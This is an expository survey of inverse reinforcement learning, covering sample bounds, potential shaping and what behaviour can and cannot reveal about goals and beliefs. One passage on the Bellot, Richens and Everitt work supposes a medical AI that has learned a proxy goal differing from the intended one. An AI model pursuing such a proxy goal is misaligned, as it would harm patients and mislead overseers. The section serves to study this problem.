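For inverse reinforcement learning, Abbeel and Ng calculated how many observed trips are enough for an app to match a driver's performance through her average totals for each feature. The unknowns are her weights on k features, and the samples are complete trips. Scale each feature so that its total for a trip lies between 0 and 1, and suppose the sizes of the weights add up to at most 1. Then

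(2k/ε²) · ln(2k/δ)

trips are enough for the app to do at most ε worse than she does, with probability at least 1 − δ.

The formula follows from Hoeffding's inequality, under which the average of n totals is off by more than t with probability at most 2 · exp(−2nt²). Summing this probability over the k features, and choosing t small enough that the errors total at most half of ε, gives the number of trips. The other half of ε allows for imperfect matching. With three features, ε at 0.1 and δ at 5%, the formula gives about 2,900 trips.

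The number of trips that is enough does not depend on the number of states, so it is the same whether the city has a thousand junctions or a million. This is partly because the app already has a model of the roads, or can simulate them, and has to estimate only the driver's averages, and partly because it does not infer her goals.

### Learning what the actions do

To infer a person's goal, an observer has to know what the person's actions lead to. Suppose an angler who makes no mistakes always fishes in the left of two pools. Both pools yield only trout and perch, and the right pool yields equal shares of each. If the left pool yields 51% trout, the angler must like trout at least as much as perch, and if it yields 49% trout, he must like perch at least as much as trout. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) uses an example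 of this form to show that a tiny difference in the environment can completely change which rewards fit the same behaviour. The observer may learn the angler's habit in a day, but needs nearly 7,000 catches from the left pool to tell 51% from 49% with a 5% chance of error.

Komanduru and Honorio (2021), in *A Lower Bound for the Sample Complexity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a lower bound on the number of samples needed by an observer who must estimate the environment. They construct a set of problems that are hard to tell apart, each with n states and two actions. The first action leads to each state with probability 1/n and is the best action in every state of every problem. The second action's probabilities differ slightly from 1/n, in a different way for each problem.

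The first action is best in a given state only if it leads to a higher average reward than the second. If we treat the reward function as a point in n-dimensional space, this condition means the point must lie on the correct side of a plane. Each state gives one such plane, and together the planes enclose a cone of acceptable reward functions. Komanduru and Honorio arrange points on a sphere, connect neighbouring points into flat facets, and give each problem the cone that extends from the sphere's centre through one facet. The cones do not overlap, so the reward function at the middle of a cone is right only for that cone's problem.

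The last step uses Fano's inequality. The simplest version of the construction has n facets and therefore n problems. With 1,000 states, identifying the problem takes log₂ 1,000, or 9.97 bits, and an observer needs at least 3.98 bits to be right half the time. The second action is so similar to the first that each observed step supplies at most 0.0049 bits, so the observer needs at least about 800 steps. In general, the number of bits needed grows like log n while the information per step shrinks like 1/n, so the minimum number of steps grows like n · log n.

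In this construction, an observer learns nothing from watching the expert, because she takes the first action in every problem and its effects are always the same. The observer can learn only by trying the second action, which the expert never takes. The theorem therefore measures how hard it is to learn the environment well enough to interpret the expert's behaviour, and an observer who already knew the environment would not need these samples.

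The same is true of the main theorem of Metelli and colleagues. They assume that the observer knows the expert's policy but not the environment, and that he can try any action in any state at any time step and see what happens. He wants to recover the feasible set, the set of all reward functions under which her policy is optimal, where rewards lie between −1 and 1. His estimate is accurate to ε if every reward function in the true set has a counterpart in the estimated set that differs from it by at most ε at every point, and vice versa. With S states, A actions and H time steps, the hardest problems require at least

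(1/1024) · (H³SA/ε²) · (½ · ln(1/δ) + S/5)

samples on average.

The observer has to learn the effects of A actions in S states separately for each of H time steps, because the effects may change from one step to the next. An error about the next state can affect the rewards of up to H later steps, so the observer needs probabilities that are H times as accurate, which takes H² times as many samples. The S in the brackets appears because each action may lead to any of S states. If the environment works the same way at every time step, H³ becomes H². Metelli and colleagues also show that trying every action in every state equally often requires a number of samples within logarithmic factors of the minimum.

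For 100 states, 5 actions, 12 steps, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 1.9 million samples. In an appendix, Metelli and colleagues consider the reverse case, in which the observer knows the environment but not the expert's policy. If the expert takes each of her actions at least 10% of the time in the states where she uses it, the minimum is only about 6,600 observations of her behaviour. This minimum does not depend on ε, because the observer only needs to know which actions she ever takes. The theorem assumes that every action she takes is optimal. The minimum grows without limit as her rarest actions become rarer.

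With these 1.9 million samples, the observer could accurately estimate the feasible set, but he still could not determine what the expert wants, because every reward function in that set explains her behaviour perfectly.

### Accepting rewards that almost fit

Another drawback of the feasible set is that finding it can require observing a person in every situation, even when her goal consists of one number. *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) shows this with a small example. A person faces one of S situations and chooses between two actions. The first always has the same reward, somewhere between −1 and 1, and the second always has a reward of 0. If she takes the first action in every situation, its reward may be anything from 0 to 1. If she takes the second action in just one situation, both actions must be equally good, so the first must also have a reward of 0. The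 observer therefore has to see what she does in every situation, which takes at least a million observations if there are a million situations.

The cause is that a reward function is either in the feasible set or outside it. Lazzati and colleagues give the example of someone who eats a muffin when cake and soup are also available. One candidate reward function gives the muffin 0.99, the cake 1 and the soup 0. Another differs only in giving the muffin 0. Neither makes the muffin the best choice, so the feasible set excludes both, although the first is nearly right.

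Their alternative is to measure how much value the person would have lost if a candidate were her true reward function:

loss = value of the best policy − value of the person's policy

The muffin eater loses 0.01 under the first candidate and 1 under the second. The observer sets a threshold and accepts every candidate whose loss is below it. In the example with a million equally likely situations, a single exception adds at most a millionth to the person's loss, so the observer doesn't need to look for it.

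To test a candidate, the observer estimates the value of the person's policy by applying the candidate to her recorded behaviour and taking the average. He estimates the value of the best policy separately, by exploring the environment and computing what an ideal planner could achieve. In an environment with few states, the exploration takes about as many samples as in Metelli and colleagues' bound. The method improves on that bound in large environments whose rewards and transition probabilities are weighted sums of d known features. The number of exploration runs is then of order (H⁵d/ε²) · (d + ln(1/δ)), apart from logarithmic factors, and does not depend on the number of states.

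The drawback is more ambiguity, since the observer now accepts everything in the feasible set and some candidates outside it. If the values of the cake and the soup are swapped in the first candidate, the muffin eater still loses only 0.01. An assistant maximising the original would serve her cake, while one maximising the swapped version would serve her soup. The reward function that is zero everywhere has a loss of zero, the best possible score. The method can also handle a person who makes mistakes, but only if the observer knows in advance roughly how much value she loses by making them.

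### Faster learning from noisy demonstrations

Many guarantees for inverse reinforcement learning have errors that shrink like 1/√n, where n is the number of demonstrations, so cutting the error to a tenth takes a hundred times as many demonstrations. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the error can shrink like 1/n, so ten times as many are enough. The proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and that the observer knows the environment and models the person as noisily rational with a fixed level of noise. The result uses no samples other than demonstrations, and the number of states may be infinite.

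The error that shrinks like 1/n measures how far the predicted behaviour is from the person's actual behaviour. The error in the weights shrinks more slowly, like 1/√n. Both rates can hold because the observer picks the weights that predict best, and prediction quality hardly changes near those weights. An error of 1% in the weights reduces predictive accuracy about a hundredth as much as an error of 10%. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also prove that, apart from logarithmic factors, no method can learn the weights faster when the model of the person is correct and the outcome of every action is certain.

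The estimate converges at the fast rate even if the model of the person is wrong, but it converges to the weights that best reproduce her behaviour, which may not be her own. If a driver always misjudges rush-hour traffic, the observer mistakes her error for a preference and becomes more certain of the wrong weights with more trips.

The theorem also measures errors in the weights by how much they affect behaviour. Suppose a commuter can choose only between toll roads and a free road along the river. Her choices depend on the sum of her liking for the river and her dislike of tolls, and observing more trips reveals that sum more precisely. But if the observer overestimates her liking for the river and underestimates her dislike of tolls by the same amount, his predictions stay the same, and his error is zero by the theorem's measure.

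## Goals that unlimited data cannot tell apart

Suppose an observer has watched a person forever and knows her planner and her exact environment, so he can work out how she would behave under any reward function. Many reward functions may still fit everything she has done. Whether that matters depends on how he wants to use the one he infers.

### Rewards that make a habit optimal

Every morning, a retired teacher can choose to spend the day at a café or a library, and she always chooses the café. If she acts optimally, her reward function must make the café at least as good a choice as the library.

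*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* turns this requirement into an exact condition for rewards that depend only on the current state. The condition involves a *discount factor* γ, a number below one by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 that comes one step later is worth 9 now. A reward function R makes a policy optimal if and only if

(P − Pₐ) · (I − γP)⁻¹ · R ≥ 0 for every action a

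R lists the reward of each state, and P gives the probabilities of moving between states under the person's own policy. Pₐ gives the same probabilities for someone who takes action a in every state, and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying R by (I − γP)⁻¹ gives each state's long-run value, which is the sum of the discounted rewards she will collect from that state onwards. The condition therefore requires that her own action leads, on average, to states at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. Oh's university lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive the condition in a few lines. An optimal person maximises today's reward plus the discounted value of what follows, and today's reward does not affect the comparison because it is the same for every action.

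Let a day at the café be worth x and a day at the library y. With γ at 0.9, the long-run value of being at the café is 10x, because she stays there forever. The long-run value of being at the library is y + 9x, because she returns to the café the next day. The condition is 10x ≥ y + 9x, which reduces to x ≥ y. So x and y could be 10 and 1, or 1 and 0.99.

They could also both be zero, because putting zeros into the condition gives 0 ≥ 0, in every environment and for every policy.

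*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) excludes the zero reward here by assuming that an optimal person takes each of her best actions some of the time. If the two places were equally good, the teacher would sometimes go to the library, so x must be greater than y. This assumption is wrong for anyone who settles ties by habit. If the teacher likes both places equally but always goes to the café out of habit, the observer would wrongly conclude that she likes the library less. Acting on that conclusion would not make her worse off, since the café is still one of her best options.

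### Moving reward along a path

Another ambiguity remains even with much richer data. A hiker starts at a car park, A, and wants to reach a lake, C, where her walk ends. She can go directly or by way of a hut, B. If we change her reward function by adding 9 to the step from A to B and subtracting 10 from the step from B to C, the route through the hut is exactly as good as before. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, the loss of 10 comes one step later, so it is worth −9 at the car park and cancels the gain.

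This is an example of *potential shaping*. A potential Φ assigns any number to each state, with zero for states where the task ends, and the new reward for a step from state s to state s′ by action a is

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, Φ is 10 at the hut and 0 elsewhere. The step to the hut adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the hiker's reward, and the step away from it subtracts 10. If she stays at the hut, each further step there changes her reward by 9 − 10 = −1. If she stays forever, these changes add up to −9 when discounted back to the car park. They cancel the 9 she gained by reaching the hut, so the value of this plan is also unchanged.

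The same cancellation happens on any path. Each step adds the discounted potential of the state it leads to, and the next step subtracts it. Over the whole path, only −Φ at the starting state remains, which is the same for every plan that starts there. Shaping therefore cannot change which plan is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) prove in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that this holds in every environment. They also prove that any other change to the rewards, except multiplying them all by a positive number, can make a different policy optimal in some environment.

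A hiker who has no feelings about the hut will walk the same routes as one who is delighted to arrive there and hates to leave.

Slips do not reveal the difference either. Shaping changes the long-run value of every action in a state by the same amount. Under noisy rationality, this multiplies every exponential in the formula by the same factor, which cancels when we divide by their sum, so the hiker's choice probabilities stay the same. Kang recounts the converse, which economists proved in 2002 and machine-learning researchers proved in 2021. If rewards depend only on the state and the action, and the observer knows β and γ, potential shaping is the only ambiguity left.

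Counting the unknowns leads to the same result. An environment with 100 states and 5 actions has 500 rewards. The five choice probabilities in each state add up to one, so behaviour supplies only four independent numbers per state, or 400 in all. The remaining 100 unknowns are the potentials, one for each state.

Economists often fill this gap by assuming a value for the reward of one action in each state. In a classic study of when to replace bus engines, the economist sets the cost of replacing an engine by hand. All other rewards can then be computed from behaviour. The assumed value is a guess about the person, and if it is wrong, the computed rewards will be wrong too. Kang regards the assumption as a normalisation that does not restrict which preferences the model can represent.

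For some purposes the guess makes no difference. In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) show that an observer who doesn't know a person's reward function can still calculate how much better one policy is than another by her own standards, even for policies she has never followed. He uses the stand-in reward that Rawat and Rust describe, the logarithm of her choice probabilities. It differs from her true reward function only by a potential, which shifts the value of every policy by the same amount and so cancels when he subtracts one value from another. The result is in units set by β and is valid only in the environment where he watched her.

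### Matching the data to the use

Skalse and colleagues offer a general way to tell when ambiguity is harmless. They first group all possible reward functions so that two are in the same group if they would produce exactly the same data. An observer with unlimited data can identify the group that contains the true reward function, but not which member of the group it is. They then group the reward functions again by what the observer wants to compute from them, such as the best policy, so that two are in the same group if they give the same answer.

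The ambiguity is harmless if each box from the first sorting fits inside a single box from the second. Writing f(R) for the data that R would produce and g(R) for the answer, the test is

f(R₁) = f(R₂) implies g(R₁) = g(R₂)

A card's suit determines its colour, so knowing the suit is enough for a game in which only the colour counts. Two suits share each colour, so knowing only the colour is not enough for a game in which the suit counts.

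The table lists what several kinds of data determine if the observer has an unlimited amount of each and the right model of the person. A "stretch" is a sequence of steps of any length, starting anywhere.

| Kind of data | What they determine | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal behaviour | The best actions in each state the person visits | How much worse the other actions are, and a potential for each state |
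| Noisily rational behaviour | Differences in long-run value between the actions in each state she can reach | A potential for each state, and how an action's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Noisy comparisons of any two stretches | The reward of every possible step | Only the rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths from a starting state | Differences in total reward between these paths | A potential that is equal at all starting states, and the rewards of unreachable steps |
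| Noiseless comparisons of any two stretches | The order of their total rewards | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments much more |

Many reward functions fit the same optimal behaviour. An observer can assign each state any long-run value, then set the rewards so that the person's own actions achieve exactly those values and all other actions fall short by any amount. If the person is noisily rational, the observer can also infer the size of each shortfall, because the person takes worse actions less often.

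If an assistant only needs the best policy for the same environment, almost all of these kinds of data are good enough. Even optimal behaviour is enough, because it shows the observer the best policy. But the assistant may be unable to carry out that policy. Suppose the teacher could also spend her days at the cinema. If she always goes to the café, her behaviour does not show whether she would prefer the cinema or the library on a day when the assistant cannot get her a taxi there.

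In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse (2025) proves that noisily rational behaviour determines the order of all policies from best to worst. Optimal behaviour is guaranteed to do so only if the environment has one state and two actions. Skalse and colleagues point out that learning algorithms often fail to find the best policy, so it may be prudent to learn the whole order.

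### How mistakes reveal the strength of a preference

A surprising feature of the table is that noisy comparisons determine more than noiseless ones. Someone who never makes a mistake picks the better of two options every time, whether it is slightly better or vastly better. Her choices reveal only the order. Someone who follows the Bradley-Terry formula makes more mistakes when the options are close, so the observer can calculate the difference in reward from the share p of choices in which she picks A over B:

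r(A) − r(B) = (1/β) · ln(p / (1 − p))

The observer can find the reward of a single step by asking her to compare it with an empty stretch, whose total reward is zero by definition. If β is 1 and she prefers the step 88% of the time, its reward is 2.

Strength of preference matters when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose the teacher ranks a sunny day at the beach above a day at the museum, and the museum above a rainy day at the beach. Her rewards for the three could be 10, 1 and 0, or 10, 9 and 0. If there is a 50% chance of rain, the beach is worth 5 on average either way. An assistant should recommend the beach in the first case and the museum in the second, but error-free comparisons of the three outcomes would be the same in both.

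Sometimes error-free comparisons reveal more, because two options happen to be equally good. Suppose a day at the café is worth 1 to her and a day at the cinema 1.9. With γ at 0.9, two café days in a row are worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, so she finds them as good as one day at the cinema. This tie fixes the ratio of the two rewards. Skalse and colleagues use an example of this form to show that noiseless comparisons can determine everything but the scale. In another of their examples, the first step has a positive reward and every later step has a reward of zero, so any positive number for the first reward fits the comparisons.

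The observer could also ask her to choose between gambles, such as the museum for certain or the beach with a 50% chance of rain. If she always maximises her average reward, her answers to all such questions reveal the relative sizes of the differences in reward between complete paths, leaving only the overall scale unknown. The observer can therefore learn the relative strength of her preferences even if she never makes a mistake.

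What we can infer about a person's preferences from her mistakes depends on how those mistakes arise. If she picks the option she prefers 80% of the time in every comparison, however close the options, her choices reveal only the order of her preferences. Even a slightly wrong assumption about the noise in her choices can distort estimates of how strong her preferences are. Suppose she picks A over B 73% of the time and C over D 99.9% of the time. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the difference in value between C and D is 6.9 times the difference between A and B. If the noise follows a bell curve instead, it is 5.0 times.

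The result also relies heavily on unlimited data. A person picks the worse option about once in 22,000 choices when β times the difference in reward is 10, and about once in 500 million when it is 20. Any realistic record would contain no such mistakes in either case, so the observer could not tell a strong preference from one twice as strong.

### When the environment changes

So far the assistant has used the reward function in the same environment in which the observer learned it. Suppose an angler decides each morning whether to fish in a pool or stay at home. Staying at home is worth 0 to him, and fishing yields either a trout or a perch with equal probability. Under one candidate reward function, each fish is worth 1 to him, while under another, a trout is worth 5 and a perch is worth −3. Fishing is worth 1 on average under both, so if he is noisily rational with β at 1, he goes on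 73% of mornings either way, and no number of observed decisions can distinguish the candidates.

Then trout become rare, and only one catch in ten is a trout. Under the first candidate, fishing is still worth 1. Under the second, it is worth

0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × (−3) = −2.2

and he would now go on only 10% of mornings. An assistant with the wrong candidate might keep driving him to a pool he no longer enjoys. The observer could have avoided this by asking the angler to compare a morning that ended with a trout and one that ended with a perch, or by watching him in both environments.

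The general theorem, by Skalse and colleagues, covers all data that depend only on the average reward of each action, including both optimal and noisily rational behaviour. It concerns two environments in which some actions have different probabilities of leading to each outcome. For any true reward function and any choice of average rewards for those actions, there is a reward function that fits the data from the first environment as well as the true one does and gives those actions the chosen averages in the second.

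To prove this, let x be the value of a trout and y the value of a perch. In the old environment, 0.5x + 0.5y must equal 1, and in the new one, 0.1x + 0.9y must equal the chosen average. Two such equations always have a common solution if the probabilities differ between the environments. For example, to make fishing worth an average of 100 in the new environment, a trout must be worth −122.75 and a perch 124.75.

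Skalse proves a stronger version using a distance that measures how differently two reward functions rank policies, from 0 for identical rankings to 1 for exactly opposite ones. If the new environment differs from the one where the behaviour was observed for even one action in one state, any observed behaviour fits pairs of reward functions whose distance in the new environment is arbitrarily close to 1.

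One of Skalse's examples shows how rankings can reverse. A robot moves on a slippery grid. When it steps right, it lands on the square directly to its right, the square above that one, or the square below it, with equal probability. One reward function gives 1 for each of these three squares. Another gives −1 for the square directly to the right, and 3 and 1 for the other two. A step right earns an average of 1 under both. Once the floor is dry, a step right always lands directly to the right, so it earns 1 under the first reward function and −1 under the second.

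These theorems allow rewards of any size, which makes small changes in the environment look more dangerous than they often are. If the share of trout fell from 50% to 49%, fishing would still be worth 0.92 on average to an angler who values trout at 5 and perch at −3. To bring the average down to −2.2, a trout would have to be worth 161 and a perch −159. An observer who can rule out such extreme values in advance has some protection against small changes, but much less against large ones.

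The theorem also requires that rewards can depend on the next state, which here is what the angler catches. If his reward depended only on the decision to go fishing, it would have to be 1 and could not be split between trout and perch in different ways. Researchers often restrict rewards to states and actions for convenience. When they infer a person's goal this way, they assume he does not care which of the possible outcomes follows his action.

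Even where that assumption is right, potential shaping can cause a similar problem. Suppose the altered reward function gives the hiker the extra 9 for taking the hut path and subtracts the 10 when she leaves the hut. A landslide then diverts the path straight to the lake. She still gains the 9 but never loses the 10, because she no longer passes through the hut. An assistant that uses this function will overvalue the path by 9. If the function had instead given the 9 for arriving at the hut, she would not receive it after the landslide.

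Changing the discount factor can also do harm. If an assistant plans for the hiker with γ at 0.8 instead of 0.9, the loss of 10 on leaving the hut counts as a loss of only 8 at the car park. The detour through the hut then looks better by 1, or by 100 if the potential at the hut is 1,000. Skalse proves that data cannot guarantee the right policy under a different discount factor if they leave potentials undetermined, except in environments where actions don't affect what happens next.

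These results are compatible with the experiment by Fu and colleagues, in which a four-legged robot with two disabled legs learned to crawl. Their method tries to separate a transferable part of the reward from the potential. Kang shows that the separation is guaranteed to succeed if the reward depends only on the state, every action has a predictable outcome, the states are sufficiently connected and covered by the data, and the training reaches its exact optimum. If any one of these conditions fails, the ambiguity returns. The experiment is evidence that the method worked for that robot, but it does not show that behaviour alone reveals which part of a reward function will transfer.

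### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

An observer who knows an agent's goal may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new environment. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) consider an AI system whose decisions, outcomes and utility the observer can see. The system always picks the decision it expects to yield the highest average utility, and it knows the effects of its decisions in the environment where it is observed. The observer does not know the system's *world model*, which is its representation of the causal mechanisms that produce those effects.

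In the main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. At first, 40% of patients have a certain level of blood pressure, whichever treatment they get. The new treatment helps all of these patients, and the old treatment helps half of them. The AI then has to treat people who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to that level.

The data show what happens to the 40% who would have had this blood pressure anyway, but not how the other 60% would respond at that level. If the AI believes that only the old treatment would help that 60%, it will expect the new treatment to help 40% of all patients and the old one to help 20% + 60% = 80%, so it will choose the old one. If it believes that only the new treatment would help them, it will expect the new treatment to help 100% of all patients and the old one 20%, so it will choose the new one. Both beliefs are consistent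 with everything the AI has observed and done.

In the AI's estimate, the advantage of the new treatment may therefore lie anywhere from −0.4 to 0.8. Without any data the range would be −1 to 1, so the behavioural data narrow it, but not enough to rule out either treatment. Bellot and colleagues show that when the change fixes a variable at a known value, a decision can be ruled out if and only if some other decision is better under every world model that fits the data. The range here is 1.2 wide because, under each treatment, 60% of patients are unobserved at the new blood pressure. If 90% of patients had started with that blood pressure, the range would be only 0.2 wide.

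The range is wider if the AI learns only that something about blood pressure has changed, but not what. Its estimate can then lie anywhere from −1 to 1, whatever the data look like. Bellot and colleagues show that if the AI also learns that 90% of the new patients have the relevant blood pressure, its estimate for those patients is at least −0.55, but they cannot lower the upper limit of 1.

Some beliefs cannot be detected from behaviour. Under one common definition of fairness, a patient is treated fairly if she would have done equally well had she belonged to a different group. If patients in her group recover 70% of the time, the AI may believe that belonging to the other group would have changed this rate by anything from −70 to +30 percentage points. The range includes zero whatever the recovery rate, so the AI's decisions and their results can never prove that it believes it is treating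 someone unfairly.

These calculations assume that the observer sees the utility the AI actually pursues. But the AI may have learned a different goal that usually agrees with the intended one. If at least 90% of the successful treatments also count as successes under that goal, the range for the medical AI widens from between −0.4 and 0.8 to between −0.64 and 0.82. If nothing connects the two goals, the range is again −1 to 1.

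## When beliefs and rationality are unknown

An observer usually has to infer a person's goal and her beliefs from the same behaviour. Suppose a woman takes an umbrella to work, although the nuisance of carrying it is a loss of 4 units of value to her. She may think that there is a 50% chance of rain and that getting wet would be a loss of 10, or that there is a 25% chance of rain and that getting wet would be a loss of 20. Either way, her expected loss without the umbrella is 5, so she takes it. A heavier umbrella would not separate the two explanations, because under both she would leave it at home once the loss from carrying it exceeded 5. Noisy rationality does not help either, since her choice probabilities would depend only on the difference between 5 and the loss from carrying the umbrella.

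The right advice depends on which explanation is true. If a reliable forecast gives a 25% chance of rain, a woman who would lose 10 by getting wet loses only 2.5 on average without the umbrella, so she should leave it at home. A woman who would lose 20 loses 5 on average without it, so she should take it.

Different beliefs can even make opposite goals look the same. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker hand in which Alice holds a full house and her opponent, Bob, can beat her only if he has the two missing tens. Alice calls, which ends the hand. She might want money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably doesn't have the tens, or she might want to seduce Bob by letting him win and have concluded from his very confident play that he does. Winning the pot would be exactly as good for her under the first goal as it would be bad under the second, and calling is rational in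 both cases.

### Bets do not separate beliefs from values

Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage proposed measuring beliefs through bets. Suppose the woman with the umbrella is equally happy with a ticket that pays $10 if it rains tomorrow and one that pays $10 if it stays dry. We would naturally conclude that she thinks there is a 50% chance of rain.

But this assumes that money is worth the same to her whether or not it rains. If she takes taxis when it rains, a dollar may be worth twice as much to her on a wet day. The two tickets are then equally good if she thinks the chance of rain is one in three, because ⅓ × 2 = ⅔ × 1. Economists call this *state-dependent utility*, meaning that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it occurs. *Do bets reveal beliefs* (Baccelli, 2017) treats it as the main problem in identifying beliefs from preferences.

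The ambiguity is very general. Let p(s) be the probability a person gives to state s, and u(x, s) the value she places on outcome x in that state. We can replace p with any other belief p′ that gives every state some chance, as long as we change her values to

u′(x, s) = u(x, s) · p(s) / p′(s)

Then p′(s) · u′(x, s) equals p(s) · u(x, s) for every outcome in every state, so every bet keeps the same average value and she makes the same choices between bets.

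Robert Aumann raised the problem in a 1971 letter to Savage. Aumann described a man whose beloved wife has a 50% chance of surviving an operation. The man would rather win 100 dollars if she survives than if a coin lands heads, because money would mean little to him after her death. An observer who ignored this would conclude he is optimistic about the operation. Savage admitted the problem was serious, but said he would live with it "until something better comes along".

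### Interpreting Karl

Philosophers have asked how much a person's physical makeup and behaviour determine about his mind. In *Radical Interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines that we know every physical fact about a man named Karl, including how he would move in circumstances that never arise, but nothing about what he believes, wants or means. Lewis proposes six principles that any interpretation of Karl must satisfy, four of which concern his language. The Rationalization Principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for his actions, which Lewis takes to mean that the actions maximise his expected utility. This principle alone would not solve the umbrella problem.

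The Principle of Charity narrows the possibilities by requiring us to represent Karl as believing and desiring what he ought to, by our own standards. The crude version gives him our beliefs and desires wherever possible. Lewis prefers a version that allows for Karl's different history, in which Karl believes roughly what someone who learns from experience as we do would believe given Karl's evidence. If Karl has just heard a forecast of a 50% chance of rain, we should assume that he believes it, and we can then infer from his umbrella that he values staying dry at 10 rather than 20. His basic values should also resemble ours, but only roughly, since his upbringing may have taught him to like raw eel.

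Lewis accepts that some questions about Karl may have no definite answer. A compulsive thief, for example, may have desires so confused that no interpretation fits them well. But Lewis refuses to accept that two different sets of beliefs and desires could both satisfy every principle perfectly. If someone proved that they could, he would conclude that we had not yet found all the principles. He calls this his credo and offers no proof of it. Even if he is right, an observer needs the missing principles as well as the facts about Karl.

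Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, argue that decision theory cannot identify a person's beliefs and desires as Lewis intended. Lewis relied on Richard Jeffrey's theory, in which people have preferences about which propositions are true. These preferences determine only the product of a proposition's probability and its desirability, measured from a neutral point of zero. Suppose Karla is considering two pieces of good news: she will have a successful career and it will snow in London next December, or she will have a successful career and it will snow in Copenhagen. On one interpretation, the London news has a probability of 20% and a desirability of 2, and the Copenhagen news 25% and 1. On another, the London news has 40% and 1, and the Copenhagen news 37.5% and ⅔. The products are 0.4 and 0.25 on both interpretations, so her preferences do not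 show which news she considers more likely.

Jeffrey's theory does yield a unique set of probabilities if Karla's desires have no upper limit, so that for every prospect there is another she would like even better. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this. They argue that every existing decision theory either fails to determine Karla's beliefs, makes demands that no ordinary person meets, or requires information that the interpreter cannot get from physical facts. They also point out that three charitable interpreters with different beliefs and desires would probably interpret Karla in three different ways. In *Radical Misinterpretation*, Elliott (2023) defends Lewis and attributes several common objections to misunderstandings of his theory.

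Lewis's interpreter has one advantage over someone who only watches Karl, because he also knows what happens in Karl's brain. Armstrong and Mindermann show how this could help by writing two short programs for Alice in the poker hand. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above 50%. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below 50%. Anyone who reads the program can see which goal she has, if the variables mean what their names suggest. The parts of a human brain have no such names, so an observer would first have to work out what they represent.

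### Patience and expectations

Behaviour over time involves another unknown, which is how much a person discounts the future. Suppose a gardener plants a tree. Planting takes effort that costs her 5, and the tree will bear a single crop next year. What the crop is worth to her now is the product of her discount factor, the chance she gives the tree of bearing fruit, and the value of the crop:

- 0.9 × 100% × 10 = 9
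- 0.5 × 100% × 18 = 9
- 0.9 × 50% × 20 = 9

A person who plants a fruit tree may be patient and like the fruit, be impatient but love it, or be patient and love it but have doubts about the tree.

Rawat and Rust count the unknowns in an environment with 100 states and 5 actions. If the observer fixes one reward in each state by assumption, the person's choices provide just enough numbers to determine the remaining rewards. No numbers are left to determine the discount factor or the 50,000 probabilities that describe where the person thinks each action leads. Choices alone therefore cannot determine the discount factor, the rewards and the beliefs together, as Rust showed in 1994 and Magnac and Thesmar in 2002.

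Economists usually assume *rational expectations*, meaning that people's beliefs match the real probabilities. The observer can then estimate the probabilities from data and treat them as the person's beliefs. If it rains on a quarter of days, he will conclude that the woman with the umbrella would lose 20 by getting wet. If she overestimates the chance of rain and would lose only 10, he has mistaken her false belief for a strong preference. Some newer methods of inverse reinforcement learning work directly from recorded steps without estimating these probabilities, but Rawat and Rust point out that these methods still implicitly make the same assumption.

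Economists often assume a value for the discount factor too, although they can sometimes estimate it. Rawat and Rust cite a 2020 proof by Abbring and Daljord that it is identifiable under rational expectations if the rewards meet certain restrictions. The gardener example shows why such restrictions help. Suppose she can also plant a tree that takes two years to bear the same crop. If her discount factor is 0.9 and she values the crop at 10, the later crop is worth 8.1 to her now, and she plants this tree as well. If her discount factor is 0.5 and she values the crop at 18, the later crop is worth only 4.5, and she doesn't. Her choice reveals her discount factor only if the observer can assume that she values both crops equally and has the right beliefs about both trees. If she wrongly thinks slow trees often die, she will seem less patient than she is.

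An observer who already knows the goal can infer beliefs instead. Anderson, Rosen, Rust and Wong (2025) did this with professional tennis players, who presumably want to win the game they are serving. The researchers set the reward at 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, and restricted the form the beliefs could take. This let them estimate what servers believed about how the direction of a serve affects their chances. They concluded that the servers' beliefs were distorted and led them to serve less well than they could have. Few activities outside sport have rules that state the goal.

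The tennis study also assumes that the players do the best they can, given what they believe. Someone who falls short of her goal may have false beliefs or may be bad at working out what to do. Rawat and Rust report that there is relatively little research on how to tell these two causes apart.

### Every goal fits every behaviour

Suppose a beginner at chess loses most of her games. The obvious explanation is that she wants to win but looks only one move ahead. Armstrong and Mindermann represent such an explanation as a pair (p, R), where R is her reward function and p is her planner. The pair is *compatible* with her policy π if the planner turns the reward function into exactly that policy:

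p(R) = π

For every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p makes the pair (p, R) compatible with π. To prove this, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Conversely, any planner that can produce π forms a compatible pair with some reward function. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no goals, and it rules out only those planners that could never produce it.

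Armstrong and Mindermann describe three *degenerate* pairs, which reproduce a person's behaviour without sensibly explaining it. They also show that reversing both parts of any compatible pair gives another one. For the chess player, the possibilities are as follows.

| Explanation | Her goal | Her planner | Moves an assistant would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary beginner | To win | Looks one move ahead | Winning moves |
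| Indifferent | None, since everything has a reward of 0 | Produces her usual moves whatever her goal is | Any moves |
| Fully rational | To make the moves she makes, with 1 for each of them and 0 for any other | Picks the move with the highest immediate reward | The moves she would make anyway |
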